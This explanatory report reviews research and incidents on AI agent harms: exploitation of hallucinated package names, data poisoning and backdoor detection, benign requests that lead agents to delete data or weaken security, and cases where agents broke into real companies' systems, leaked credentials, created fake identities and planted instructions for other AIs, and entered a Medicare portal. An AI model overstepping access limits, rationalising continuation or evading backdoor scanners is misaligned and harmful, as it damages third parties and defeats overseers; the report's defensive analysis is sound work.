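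These rates are high, but the coding tests centred on one recent project, and agents would probably do better with older, more famous ones. The attack also relies on prompt injection, because the model only supplies the wrong name and the harm comes from hidden instructions in the fetched files. In the coding tests, the agents carried out those instructions in 20% to 65% of all attempts. The model's mistake saves the attacker from having to get hostile text in front of an agent without knowing who its user is, which is normally the hardest step.

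An invented package name can also spread through files written for agents. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced a nonexistent npm package to a batch of 47 AI-written skills published in October 2025. By January 2026, 237 repositories contained instructions to run it, nearly all copied from the original batch. Eriksen registered the name with a harmless package before an attacker could. After the first day's automated scans, the package received one to four downloads a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the skills. There were too few downloads to rule out curious people or late scanners, and nobody was harmed.

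None of these studies measures how often an agent installs an invented package during normal work. Churilov tested models without tools and notes that looking up package names could remove the problem. An agent that checks a registry or a project's official page may well make fewer of these mistakes than a model answering from memory. But when it does make one, a limit on what it can install or which servers it can contact may be the only remaining protection.

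### Is it poisoning if the scammers were aiming at people?

Whether the fake documentation counts as data poisoning depends partly on what the scammers intended. Rashid argues that they built their fake GitHub accounts for AI training pipelines to index. The evidence is that the accounts had detailed profiles, linked social media and believable coding activity. But these would also win the trust of human developers and help the pages rank in search engines. The scammers could have been targeting all three, and nobody has published anything from them that would settle the question.

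The two-month gap between the domain's registration and the theft suggests that training data was at most a secondary target. A scammer who wants money soon has little reason to wait for a company to collect new data, train a model and release it. A page that a chatbot can find through web search works within days, and the scammer can change it when someone blocks the address.

Attackers who use invented packages and domains exploit an error that the model already makes. They change nothing in the training data, so this is not poisoning. Under NIST's three classes of risk, it counts as a fault in an uncompromised model, even though a criminal exploits it.

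An attacker's intent also affects how easily a defender can find the malicious material. Someone who plants text on the web to create a backdoor would try to keep it hidden until the trigger appears. Fraudsters who want human victims have to advertise, so their pages are public and security companies eventually list many of them. A developer could remove the listed addresses from the data before training, which would partly protect against absorbed scams but do almost nothing against a careful poisoner.

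Over time, the author's intent may become impossible to trace. If a later model trains on one of the projects Rashid found, it will learn the scammers' address from a developer who copied the code in good faith and was a victim of the same scam.

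## Do uncompromised agents damage files or leak data on harmless tasks?

Agents that nobody has tampered with sometimes delete files or weaken a computer's security on harmless tasks, even when no scam page or hostile text is involved. Researchers can easily find requests that cause this, but they know much less about how often it happens in ordinary work. The best-documented damage to real systems comes mostly from security tests in which people told the agents to break into something, so it is only indirect evidence about harmless tasks.

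### Searching for requests that go wrong

Early tests relied on scenarios that researchers wrote by hand, so someone had to think of a possible failure before testing for it. ToolEmu (2024) used a language model to simulate the tools an agent called, so a mistake could not damage anything real. OS-Harm (2025) tested agents on a working desktop. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a system called AutoElicit to come up with possible failures automatically. They tested computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by reading the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard.

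In their main example, a user asks an agent to create an account with limited privileges for logging in to a machine remotely. The agent turns on password logins for the whole machine instead of only for the new account. This makes the machine easier to break into, although the user wanted tighter security.

The researchers call this an unintended behaviour, which they define as an unsafe action that departs from what the user meant, in response to a harmless instruction in a harmless environment, with no adversary involved. It can be one bad step or a series of steps that each look fine. The agent must also have worked towards the harmful result deliberately, which the researchers judge mainly from its written reasoning. The definition excludes plain mistakes, such as clicking Delete instead of Save when the agent means to keep a file.

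AutoElicit starts from tasks in OSWorld, a public benchmark of everyday computer work, and changes the wording in three steps:

1. A language model studies the starting screen and a record of an agent doing the task. It proposes a harm that could plausibly occur and a slightly altered request that makes the harm more likely.
2. Three other models score the proposal. The request must sound like something a user would type, have a realistic safe reading and not ask for the harm.
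3. The agent carries out the request. If it does no harm, a model reads the record of the attempt and rewrites the request, and the new version has to pass the same checks. This continues for up to ten rounds.

The first two steps produced 361 starting variations of 66 tasks and cost a few hundred dollars. The table shows how often the third step ended in harm when GPT-5 did the rewriting.

| Agent | Starting variations tested | Harm on operating-system tasks | Harm on tasks using several applications |
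|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 303 | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 307 | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 120 | 85.0% | 86.7% |

The automated evaluator rated most of these harms low or medium in severity. About one in ten of Haiku's starting variations led to harm that the evaluator rated high or critical.

Three researchers checked a sample of the results by majority vote. They confirmed 79.5% of the harmful cases and 98% of the harmless ones. If 79.5% of all Haiku's harmful cases were confirmed, its two rates would fall to about 58% and 48%. This correction is rough because the sample overrepresented severe cases and the reviewers rejected a case if the evaluator had misread any part of it.

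### Why 72.5% is not an everyday rate

For Haiku, the search found a harmful version of 72.5% of the starting variations within ten rounds. This does not mean that Haiku does harm on 72.5% of requests. Between 68.8% and 86.2% of the successful searches needed at least one rewrite, so fewer than a quarter of Haiku's starting variations caused harm unchanged. A model had written even the starting variations to make harm more likely.

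Jones and colleagues also ran each original task five times with Haiku and with Operator and, for each agent, kept only the tasks on which it had done no harm. This shows that the agents did not routinely do harm on these tasks, but five runs are too few to rule out occasional harm. If an agent had a 10% chance of doing harm each time it ran a task, it would complete five runs without harm 59% of the time. In ten more runs with the same wording, it would do harm at least once 65% of the time.

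The discarded tasks suggest that chance explains only a small part of the result. Haiku's figures cover 58 of the 66 tasks and Operator's cover 56, so the evaluator seems to have found harm in at least one of five runs with the original wording on 8 tasks for Haiku and 10 for Operator. If all 66 tasks were equally risky, losing 8 of them would correspond to about a 2.5% chance of harm per run. At that rate, ten attempts would cause harm at least once only about 22% of the time, far less often than the search did, so the rewording clearly mattered.

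Those discarded tasks are also the closest the study comes to measuring how often agents cause harm in everyday use. They imply harm in at least 2% to 3% of runs on unaltered requests. But the researchers picked the tasks by hand and kept those where harm was plausible, and their evaluator sometimes flags harmless runs as harmful, so the average rate for an office worker's requests could be much lower.

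### The same requests on other models

Jones and colleagues tested whether requests tailored to one agent also cause harm with others. They took 117 requests that people had confirmed as causing harm with Haiku or Opus and gave them unchanged to seven other agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, 35.0% to 53.8% of the requests caused harm at least once. The rate for Claude 4.5 Sonnet was 41.0%. The risk on a single attempt would be lower, but the results show that the weakness extends beyond the models the requests were tailored to.

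On all seven agents, requests found with Opus caused harm more often than requests found with Haiku, a weaker model. Two open-weight agents, EvoCUA-32B and EvoCUA-8B, were the least affected, even though they perform about as well as Sonnet and Operator on OSWorld. This suggests that an agent can become more careful without becoming less useful.

Jones and colleagues tested the newest model in their study, Claude 4.6 Opus (released in 2026), on the starting variations that had led to the most severe harm with Haiku. The search succeeded for 80% of the operating-system variations and 70% of those using several applications, compared with 93.3% and 90.0% for Claude 4.5 Opus under automated scoring. After full human review, the older model's figures fell to 56.7% and 80.0%, while the newer model's results had only a preliminary human check. The results look like modest progress, though the worst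 cases for one model are a poor sample for judging another. Anthropic has since released several more generations of models.

In the successful requests, agents often deleted too much when asked vaguely to clean something up. More generally, they did not reliably preserve data, keep changes narrow or use the fewest privileges needed unless the user explicitly asked them to.

Vague wording and learned behaviour both contribute to these failures. Every request had a safe reading, but the agent acted on an unsafe one, where a careful assistant would have chosen the safe reading or asked about it. The study did not examine how the models were trained, so it can't show whether training taught them to prefer the broader action or just didn't teach them to avoid it.

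### Should a plain mistake count?

Jones and colleagues exclude plain mistakes because they expect these to disappear as models become more capable. They want to isolate cases where the agent fails to understand or respect what the user meant, which better clicking and typing would not fix.

Five researchers took a broader view in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, sent to CAISI in March 2026. They argue that an agent can be a security threat without pursuing a misaligned goal, simply because it behaves inconsistently. For example, an airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts does not enforce the airline's policy, even though nobody has attacked it. CAISI's third class of risk, harmful behaviour by uncompromised models, is broad enough to cover both views.

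Their evidence comes from 14 models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and released between early 2024 and late 2025. Over more than 500 benchmark runs, the researchers measured four aspects of reliability:

- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same results, by similar steps, when it repeats a task. They ran each task five times and found that outcomes often differed. Larger models were sometimes less consistent, which the researchers attribute to their having more ways to approach a task.
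- **Robustness:** whether an agent copes with changed conditions. Agents often handled technical faults such as timeouts well, but could fail when a request was merely reworded.
- **Predictability:** whether an agent's confidence matches its results. On open-ended tasks, agents became no better over 18 months at telling the tasks they would complete from those they would fail.
- **Safety:** how often an agent breaks explicit rules, such as one against exposing personal information, and how much harm results.

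Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. This is a serious reason to doubt that mistakes will disappear as models become more capable. But the Princeton researchers' measure of overall reliability combines only the first three aspects and excludes safety, the one that measures harm directly. Elsewhere in the response, they report that safety has improved in recent models. Their evidence therefore shows that agents remained erratic, but not that they were doing as much damage as before.

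The Princeton researchers suggest that safety improved and consistency did not because developers had trained for safety but were not yet trying to improve consistency. If they are right, erratic behaviour also results partly from training, and better training could reduce it.

It is also hard to tell a mistake from an unintended behaviour. Operator does not show its reasoning, so Jones and colleagues had to infer its intentions from its actions. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misread the request or lost track of which folder was open, and the log of its actions could look the same either way. The Princeton definition makes more sense for the owner of the files, who loses the same files in both cases. The narrower definition is more useful to someone trying to correct the model, because a habit of reading requests too broadly needs a different fix from poor mouse control.

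### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected.

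In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records from a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional one. It attacked the company in four separate runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an earlier account of the first three incidents, adds that the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

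In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the package sent that company's access credentials back to the model, which used them to get into the company's database. The model had no information that the company existed when it published the package.

In the third case, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic has examined the fourth case only briefly.

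In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had been told that everything they could reach was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models also had two faults: they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and they were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

The change followed experiments in which Anthropic's researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and altered the evidence they saw. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued the attack in most of its restarted runs, so its good decision may have been luck.

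These results support Anthropic's later explanation better than the models' statements do. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic now says it relied too heavily on such statements in July. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

Anthropic also searched its training data for the cause and found no single one. Some reinforcement learning runs contained the biased reasoning, but it did not become more common as training went on. Adding training tasks aimed at good behaviour reduced it, although nobody has shown how it arose.

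In a simulated version of one such exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In the simulated replication of the package incident, the two newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% therefore does not measure how often they would knowingly attack a real company.

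### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, but it had given its agents internet access on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a security exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no harm from the actions, though some had limited real-world effects.

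The overall rate was 8%, but it varied widely between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. All seven models worked under broadly the same permissive conditions, so those conditions can't be the whole explanation.

The 21% is still an unreliable estimate, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent and the runs were not independent. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. An agent also planted instructions for other AI systems to find and follow. If someone's agent had followed them, the result would have been an ordinary prompt injection attack on that person, though nobody had told the agent that wrote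 the instructions to attack them.

In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the exercise had no permitted solution. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but agents also broke rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

### A request to research medical spending

The breach of an Australian government site is more relevant to harmless tasks, because the agent had been asked only to research medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages released in parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

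OpenAI told the Australian agency responsible that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed its files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted anything. The agency confirmed that the portal had a security flaw, but the other findings are OpenAI's own.

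In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said that its models had accessed Australian government sites during "internal training and evaluation". Training that scores only the final answer could reward a break-in as much as honest research, but there is no evidence that such training led the agent to break in.

### Separating the causes

The table sorts the possible causes of the incidents that have been examined most closely, together with the Medicare breach.

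| Incident | Vague instruction | Excessive permission | Faulty test set-up | Learned tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 deletes a company's records | The prompt did not say which systems were off limits | Internet access, by accident | The fictional target had a real company's name, and the prompt wrongly ruled out internet access | Likely, but clues about authorisation made a large difference |
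| Mythos 5 leaks a company's credentials | The prompt did not say which systems were off limits | Internet access, by accident | The prompt wrongly ruled out internet access | Well supported, because clearer evidence barely changed its actions |
| Agents target real people in AISI's test | No instruction against deceiving people or misusing the internet | Internet access, on purpose | Some prompts implied that no permitted solution existed | Well supported for Mythos 5, because most models under similar conditions did nothing of the kind |
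| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | Unclear | Internet access without the usual safeguards of public models | Unclear | Plausible, because the task did not call for a break-in |

In every case, tighter limits on what the agent could access would probably have prevented the harm. The models' tendencies still matter, because people who use an agent to tidy files or research spending will often leave the limits vague and the internet connected, much as the testers did. Anthropic considers the behaviour it found unlikely in ordinary use because such people don't normally order an attack. In the Medicare breach, however, a research task was enough to lead to harm.

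These incidents don't show how often agents cause such harm in everyday use. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But many of the transcripts came from tests and training, and Anthropic began the search by looking for signs of internet access, so it would have missed an agent that wiped a user's folder on an offline machine.

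The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. The two companies that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the break-ins. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed billions of old runs, and it notified the Australian government almost three months after the breach. A person who loses a few files because an agent did more than it was asked has no comparable record of past runs to search, and may never learn why the files disappeared.

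## How can a model be tested for harmful behaviour it has already learned?

A tester can create specific conditions and observe whether the model does harm under them. No published test can show that the model is harmless under all other conditions, and an attacker who plants a backdoor will choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. Careful test design makes each result trustworthy, but finding an unknown trigger is harder. The chance of finding one depends on whether the tester has the model's weights, its training data or only an interface for sending it requests.

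### Why ordinary evaluation misses a backdoor

Companies often choose a model by its benchmark scores, but Hu and colleagues and Pallakonda and colleagues each planted backdoors that hardly changed those scores. A benchmark score is an average over ordinary questions, which a backdoored model answers normally.

Pallakonda and colleagues also tested the models on four benchmarks of truthfulness and safety, to see whether the poison had affected their behaviour more generally. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, and XSTest includes harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse because they sound dangerous. The table gives the scores for the larger, 8-billion-parameter model.

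| Benchmark | Original model | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 67.0 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| BBQ | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| XSTest | 78.3 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 42.2 | 35.4 | 33.0 |

On TruthfulQA, the poisoned model scored 11 points lower than the original, but the cleanly trained model fell just as far, so ordinary fine-tuning explains the drop. A tester without the clean model might have blamed the poison. On XSTest, the poisoned model did better than the clean one. Only the gap between them on BBQ looks suspicious, and it shrank to 1.6 points in the smaller model. The researchers had one clean model of each size, so they could not rule out chance.

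Most benchmarks test models in plain chat, so they would not trigger a backdoor like Haryati and Zychlinski's, which needs a command line.

### What a sound test includes

Published experiments offer a set of precautions, each of which rules out a different mistake.

| Feature of the test | Example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs known to be harmless | Jones and colleagues' AutoElicit search kept only requests with a realistic safe reading | A prompt injection, or a user who asked for the harm |
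| The tools of the real deployment | Haryati and Zychlinski's model behaved normally until it had a command line | A good result that holds only in a chat window |
| An isolated system with canary secrets and inert destinations | Pallakonda and colleagues used an upload address that did not exist | Harm to real people, and doubt about whether a secret left the machine |
| Scoring of actions, not replies | The same models leaked credentials and never mentioned it | A misleading account by the agent |
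| Repeated runs | Hu and colleagues tried each request 32 times | Missing a behaviour that appears only sometimes |
| A comparison model without the suspect training | Pallakonda and colleagues trained a model on the clean conversations alone | Blaming the poison for something ordinary training caused |
| Matched prompts without the suspected condition | They sent the same requests with an earlier year | Mistaking general misbehaviour for a response to the trigger |

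A canary secret is a fake credential that the tester leaves where the agent can find it, so that any use or leak of it shows up. An inert destination receives whatever the agent sends and passes nothing on. With both in place, the tester can let a harmful action finish and see what left the machine. The tester should look for the canary in all outgoing traffic, because Zhang and Pei's agents hid private details in what looked like a search. The tester should also check from outside the test environment that it is isolated, because Anthropic's models broke into real companies from exercises that their prompts described as having no internet access.

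Matched prompts are most useful when they differ from the triggered ones as little as possible. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained models with decoys, opening phrases that shared some of the trigger's words but led to honest answers. A detector that flagged a phrase only because it was unusual would pick a decoy and fail. Similarly, a tester who suspects that a company's file paths trigger harmful behaviour could send the same request with another company's name in the path.

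### How much do 1,000 clean runs prove?

Suppose a tester runs an agent 1,000 times on harmless tasks and sees no harm. If the agent does harm with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − *p*)^1000, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 0.3%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%, but cannot conclude that it is zero. A company that gave the agent 10,000 such tasks a day could still see about 30 harmful actions daily.

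If a model runs *n* times without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/*n*. Pallakonda and colleagues applied this rule to their cleanly trained models, which leaked nothing in 12,000 trials, and got a limit of 0.025%. The trials reused the same 1,000 prompts across two models, two settings and three random seeds, so the result is strong evidence about those prompts but less so about others.

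The rule also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones, and a backdoor can break that assumption. Suppose the trigger occurs in one of every 100,000 natural contexts. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen tests include it at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000, or about 1%. A tester would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance. Even a test that includes the trigger might not produce the harm. The strongest backdoor in Hu and colleagues' study produced its command on about half of single attempts. At that rate, the chance of seeing the harm in 1,000 tests would be about 0.5%.

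Such a model does harm on at most one task in 100,000, well below the 0.3% that the first calculation allows. But that rate is an average across all users, and a company whose name is the trigger could have it in every folder. The company should therefore build its tests from its own file paths, tools and account names rather than from a public collection of prompts. For a date trigger, one extra run with a later date is more useful than any number of random tests.

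### Testing through an interface

A tester who can use a model only through its interface can vary the inputs and record what the model does. Automated search helps when the harm has many possible causes. AutoElicit reworded ordinary requests and found versions that led to harmful behaviour. Chen and colleagues turned known scam pages into programming requests and found scam addresses in the code that models wrote. Pallakonda and colleagues propose a broader stress test, which would vary the context, tools and sampling settings and probe more intensively wherever the model's behaviour began to change. They consider how to build such a test an open question.

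A deliberately hidden trigger is hard to find even for people who know that one exists. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find the backdoors in three large models. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* (zxsimon) reports that each had 671 billion parameters, and that contestants received the full weights, an interface that returned replies and internal activity, and a smaller model to practise on. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* (tushard) cites an update from the firm that about 15 people found the practice model's trigger and three worked out the trigger in one of the large models. Nobody fully identified the triggers in the other two.

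The practice model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but Jane Street found that general mentions of pi often set it off too, which must have made it easier to find. In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, one contestant describes failing with prompts and internal activity, then solving some of the models by working with the weights. The contest results can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because the counts don't include the people who tried and failed. Unlike a company testing a downloaded model, the contestants knew that every model had a backdoor.

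### Raising the temperature

A tester who has the model's weights has more control over how it runs, including its temperature, which sets how randomly it chooses each word. At zero the model always picks the most likely word, and at high settings it picks unlikely ones more often. Pallakonda and colleagues reasoned that a high temperature would weaken the link between trigger and payload, so that a backdoored model would occasionally produce the payload without the trigger.

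The researchers sent their models 1,000 requests without the trigger, once at temperature zero and ten times at each higher temperature. The six poisoned models leaked credentials on at most 0.6% of requests at zero and on 2.1% to 4.1% at the highest temperature. The cleanly trained models leaked nothing at either setting. The researchers flagged a model if it leaked credentials in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials at the highest temperature. This rule flagged all six poisoned models and none of the clean ones.

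The method needs no trigger, training data or comparison model, but it needs a way to recognise the harmful call. The researchers searched the output for an address they had planted. A real tester would not know the address, and a model running at a very high temperature also makes strange calls that mean nothing. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that their screening classifier could recognise the harmful calls, but they did not test this on other payloads. In a separate test, the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless calls, several times the rate at which the backdoors leaked. A tester might do better by checking the flagged calls for a recurring command or destination.

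An attacker can also reduce the leakage. The researchers gave some poisoned models further reinforcement learning that penalised the upload when the trigger was absent. In the smaller model, this cut the rate of untriggered uploads at the highest temperature from 3.0% to 2.1%. That rate is still high enough for the test to flag the model, but the researchers did not design the training specifically to defeat the test.

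### Comparing the weights with a clean model's

A large distributor of models could instead look for signs of poisoning in the weights. Fine-tuning always changes the weights, so a change alone isn't evidence of poisoning. Pallakonda and colleagues measured how much each poisoned model's weights differed from the original's and compared this with the difference for a clean model trained the same way. Their measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, ranges from 0 for identical distributions of numbers to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

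The largest shift in any part of the poisoned model was 2.20 times the clean model's at 4 billion parameters and 1.46 times at 8 billion. But the poisoned models were trained on twice as much data, and so for about twice as many steps. When the researchers compared models after equal numbers of steps, the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25, so the larger model would fall below their suggested threshold of 1.3. A second measure, based on the models' internal activity, separated the larger model from its clean counterpart but barely separated the smaller one.

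These thresholds come from one clean training run at each size, so nobody knows how much two clean models would differ by chance. The audit also depends on the distributor knowing how the publisher trained the model, which an attacker could lie about. The poisoned models were trained on 3,181 poisoned examples, about three times as many as the backdoor usually needed, and an attacker who used fewer might leave a smaller trace in the model.

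IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran TrojAI, a multi-year programme on hidden backdoors in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that analysing a model's weights is fast and works best on small models when clean reference models are available, but works much less well on large ones. Detectors also tended to fit the models that the programme supplied and to do worse on new kinds. Trigger inversion, which works back from the model to the input that sets off the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew, though it needs far more computing.

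### Reading internal activity

In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that simple classifiers called linear probes could detect when a model with a known backdoor was about to misbehave. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model as it processes a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives the probes' AUROC as above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes were trained on general pairs of statements that did not contain the trigger.

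The result was encouraging, but a probe can raise an alarm when the trigger appears, and someone testing a new model doesn't have the trigger. In the Microsoft study *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) consider such methods impractical because they require prompts that activate the backdoor. Reese and colleagues also found that probes worked on language models, but how well they worked depended heavily on how the attacker had inserted the behaviour.

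*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined the internal features of models with harmless backdoors that made them switch from English to French or German. Some features distinguished prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the change of language. A tester who finds such a feature may therefore still be unable to turn the behaviour off.

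### Recovering an unknown trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs only the model's files and assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from, and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often produce whole poisoned examples, with the trigger included.
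2. It finds fragments of text that recur in this output.
3. It adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and unlike the model's normal answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes what the model does.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because many backdoors respond to part of it. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time. In one case, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate at which the model wrote insecure code.

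Khilar's scanner checks a suspect model without running it. It scores each word or part of a word by how much it is affected by the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted model. These scores work badly on their own because any two fine-tuned versions of a model change in similar ways. Khilar therefore compares each score with the scores from at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the same original model. In one example the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the scanner picked out "ledger" from 49,152 candidates.

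A third approach looks for the trigger's subject rather than its exact wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The clean model never saw the trigger during this training, so it did not learn to imitate the backdoor. The researchers then gave both models 518 groups of prompts on varied subjects and ranked the groups by how much the two models differed. One of their backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Plain questions about Harry Potter did not activate this backdoor, but the group containing them still ranked first.

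| Scanner | What it needs | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged | Size of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The weights | 36 of 41 with a fixed reply; 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 | 0.27 to 14 billion parameters |
| Khilar | The weights, the original model and five or more clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 (2 of 6 without a correction for differences in training) | Under 1 billion |
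| Haselhorst and colleagues | The weights, a clean model and a broad set of prompts | 8 of 8 | No verdict on the whole model, only a ranking of prompts | 7 to 9 billion |

The false-alarm figures come from very few clean models. By the same calculation as for the 1,000 clean runs, no false alarms among 13 models is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%, and none among 6 with a rate of up to 39%. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean flagging about 33,000 of the 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, and someone would have to examine each one flagged.

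Haselhorst and colleagues' eight out of eight detections came from prompts that contained the real trigger, which a tester would not have. The tester would have to rely on related prompts, as with Harry Potter, and a meaningless string of characters has no related prompts. The researchers do not expect their method to find such a trigger from ordinary text. When they tried Microsoft's extraction method on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak signs of memorised poison, so Microsoft's scanner will not work on every model either. Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the backdoor came from fine-tuning, and a poisoned document among billions of pretraining pages might be much harder to extract.

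None of these tests used a model that made a harmful tool call. The models in Microsoft's study repeated an insult or wrote insecure code, and Khilar's models agreed with users' wrong answers. TrojAI did not cover agents, or models above 7 billion parameters. Microsoft's scanner worked best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply, so it may also work well on a backdoor that always issues the same command. But its last step checks for either similar replies or insecure code, so anyone testing an agent would have to add a measure for tool calls. The scanner can't be used on a model that is available only through an interface, and Microsoft recommends it as one of several layers of defence.

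Attackers may also adapt. Khilar showed that someone who knew the scoring method could train a model to avoid detection without weakening the backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar evasion against their own method, the evasion damaged the backdoor, which then responded to fewer than half of its triggers. They tested only one backdoor, so it is too early to call the method robust.

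Scanners may not be able to detect every backdoor. Khilar reviews mathematical proofs that an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor in certain kinds of network from every efficient inspection. These proofs don't cover an attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data, and the successful scanners were all used on models that had learned their backdoors from examples.

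### Finding a tendency and proving where it came from

A good test can show that a model tends to upload credentials when the date is 2026 but not when it is 2025. That tendency is reason enough to stop using the model, even though the test doesn't show that anyone planted it.

Clean models can behave as though they have backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, in which a model learns a misleading shortcut from its data, such as always associating cows with grass. An outsider can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, and these shortcuts caused persistent false alarms in the TrojAI programme. Haselhorst and colleagues found that Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, stood out modestly on politically sensitive Chinese topics. A comparison suggested that post-training was responsible, but they concluded that their method could not show whether the developer had intended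 the effect.

A tester who can only query the model can get some evidence from the payload. A model is unlikely to invent a working command that sends passwords to a stranger's server, so such a command suggests that someone wrote it with malicious intent. But the command doesn't show that anyone was targeting the model, because the model could have learned it from a fraudulent web page written for people. A tester with access to the weights may get better evidence. If the Microsoft scanner extracts an example that pairs the trigger with the harmful response, that example is probably a copy of what the model learned from.

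A tester who has the training data can run the strongest test, which is to remove the suspect examples and train the model again. Finding those examples may be difficult, as it was for the guardrail models that Boisvert and colleagues tried. Retraining a small model takes little computing power. Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned theirs in about half an hour on four Nvidia A100 chips. For a backdoor planted in pretraining, the tester would have to repeat the pretraining, which only a large developer could afford for a commercial model.

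To check whether suspect training examples caused a harmful behaviour, a tester should train several models with the examples and several without. A single model retrained without them might behave well by luck, because when the number of poisoned examples is near the minimum needed for a backdoor, whether a model learns it depends largely on chance. If only the models trained with the examples misbehave, the examples caused the behaviour. This doesn't identify who wrote the examples, because a publisher who unknowingly downloaded a poisoned dataset could release the same model as one who poisoned it on purpose.

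## What limits the damage if the tests miss it?

A learned tendency does no damage until the agent acts on it, and software outside the model can block or undo many actions without knowing their cause. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why the company's coding agent might do something dangerous: too much eagerness, an honest mistake, a prompt injection or a goal of its own. The response to all four is to block the action. The list doesn't include backdoors, but a command planted through a backdoor would have to pass the same check.

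The safeguards differ in whether they help against planted behaviour, absorbed behaviour or behaviour that arose without malice.

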